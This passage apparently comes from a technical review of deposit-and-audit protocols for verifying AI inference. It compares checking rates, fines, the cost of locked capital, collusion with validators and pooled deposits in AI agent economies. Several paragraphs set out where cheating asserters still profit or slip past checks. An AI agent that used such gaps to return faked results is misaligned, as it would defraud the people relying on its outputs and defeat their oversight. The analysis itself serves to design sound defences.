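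For a compressed version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the fitted curve gives a signal of 0.57 if the asserter always cheats and 0.08 if it cheats on 10% of queries. With a basic checking rate of 1% and the suggested settings, the protocol would eventually check about 30% of answers in the first case and 5% in the second. The tests used 200 prompts built from templates, so real workloads may give weaker or noisier signals. The calculation also assumes that honest asserters cause no suspicion.

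In simulations where the basic fine was deliberately low, the mechanism reduced the profit from cheating by 31% to 54% but didn't eliminate it. With a basic fine of 20%, the best constant rate of cheating still earned about 3% more than honest work, but this gain disappeared at 30%. The proof covers only asserters who cheat at a constant rate, and Shang and colleagues leave open whether it extends to every strategy.

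Some of the deposits they calculate are too small to deter cheating through fines alone. With frequent checks, they find that a deposit of 0.23 rewards is enough, but an asserter saves 0.25 rewards each time it cheats, which is more than it would lose if it forfeited the whole deposit. Fines alone also can't support their claim that the required deposit stays limited however long an asserter expects to remain. Each fine takes only part of what is left of the deposit, so a patient enough asserter's savings must eventually exceed any fixed deposit unless the protocol also excludes cheaters.

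### The cost of locked capital

The earlier case for rare checks and heavy fines left out the cost of locking up a deposit. The calculation below balances this cost against the cost of checks. It uses the rewards from Zhang and Wang, who did not do this calculation themselves.

Let k be the cost of locking up one unit of money for the time one task takes. A check costs R_V, the validator's reward, so security costs pR_V + kS per task. The incentive condition without collusion requires p(R + S) to be at least C. Setting the two sides equal gives S = C/p − R, and the cost becomes

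pR_V + kC/p − kR.

More checks increase the first term and reduce the second. The total is lowest when

p = √(kC/R_V) and R + S = √(CR_V/k).

If money earns 5% a year elsewhere and the asserter does a million tasks a year, one after another, then k is 5 in 100 million. With R_V = 1.2C, the best value of R + S is about 4,900C and the best checking rate is about 0.02%. Checks and locked capital each cost about 0.00024C per task, for a total of about 0.0005C. With a deposit of 150C and a checking rate of 0.66%, the total would be 0.008C, about 16 times as much.

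| Tasks per year | Best R + S | Best checking rate | Security cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 155C | 0.65% | 0.015C |
| 10,000 | 490C | 0.20% | 0.005C |
| 100,000 | 1,550C | 0.065% | 0.0015C |
| 1,000,000 | 4,900C | 0.020% | 0.0005C |

Zhang and Wang's deposit is therefore about right for an asserter with 1,000 tasks a year, but a busier one should deposit more and be checked less often. Doubling or halving the best checking rate, and adjusting the deposit to match, raises the security cost by only 25%, so the exact choice isn't critical. Open tasks also add proportionally less to the larger deposit. At 4,900C and a checking rate of 0.02%, having 1,000 tasks open at once raises the required deposit by only about a tenth.

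When a fraud could earn a lot, it is cheaper to check every result than to rely on a large deposit. If an inference costs one cent and a fraud could earn $1 million, the deposit of $135 million calculated above would cost $6.75 per task, even for an asserter with a million tasks a year, while checking the result would cost 1.2 cents. With these figures, checking every result is cheapest once a fraud could earn more than $240,000. A deposit is then needed mainly to deter collusion. If one check in ten goes to a partner who confirms the fraud, the asserter must deposit about $111,000 for every $1 million it could gain.

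High deposits can also drive honest asserters away. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), which studies markets for AI agents, suggests that deposits could defeat their purpose once the cost of capital exceeds the profit from honest work. In Zhang and Wang's example, an asserter earns 0.2C per task, and a deposit of 150C costs 7.5C a year at 5% interest, so an asserter with fewer than 38 tasks a year would lose money.

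Some asserters can't afford a large enough deposit. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for an economy of AI agents, requires a deposit of about 3.76 times the value at stake for each high-risk task, and acknowledges that this is too much for small operators. It therefore lets several agents pool their deposits and share any fine in fixed proportions. But an agent that bears only a tenth of each fine has a tenth of the incentive to be honest, so the pooled deposit would have to be ten times as large as an individual one to deter that agent equally.
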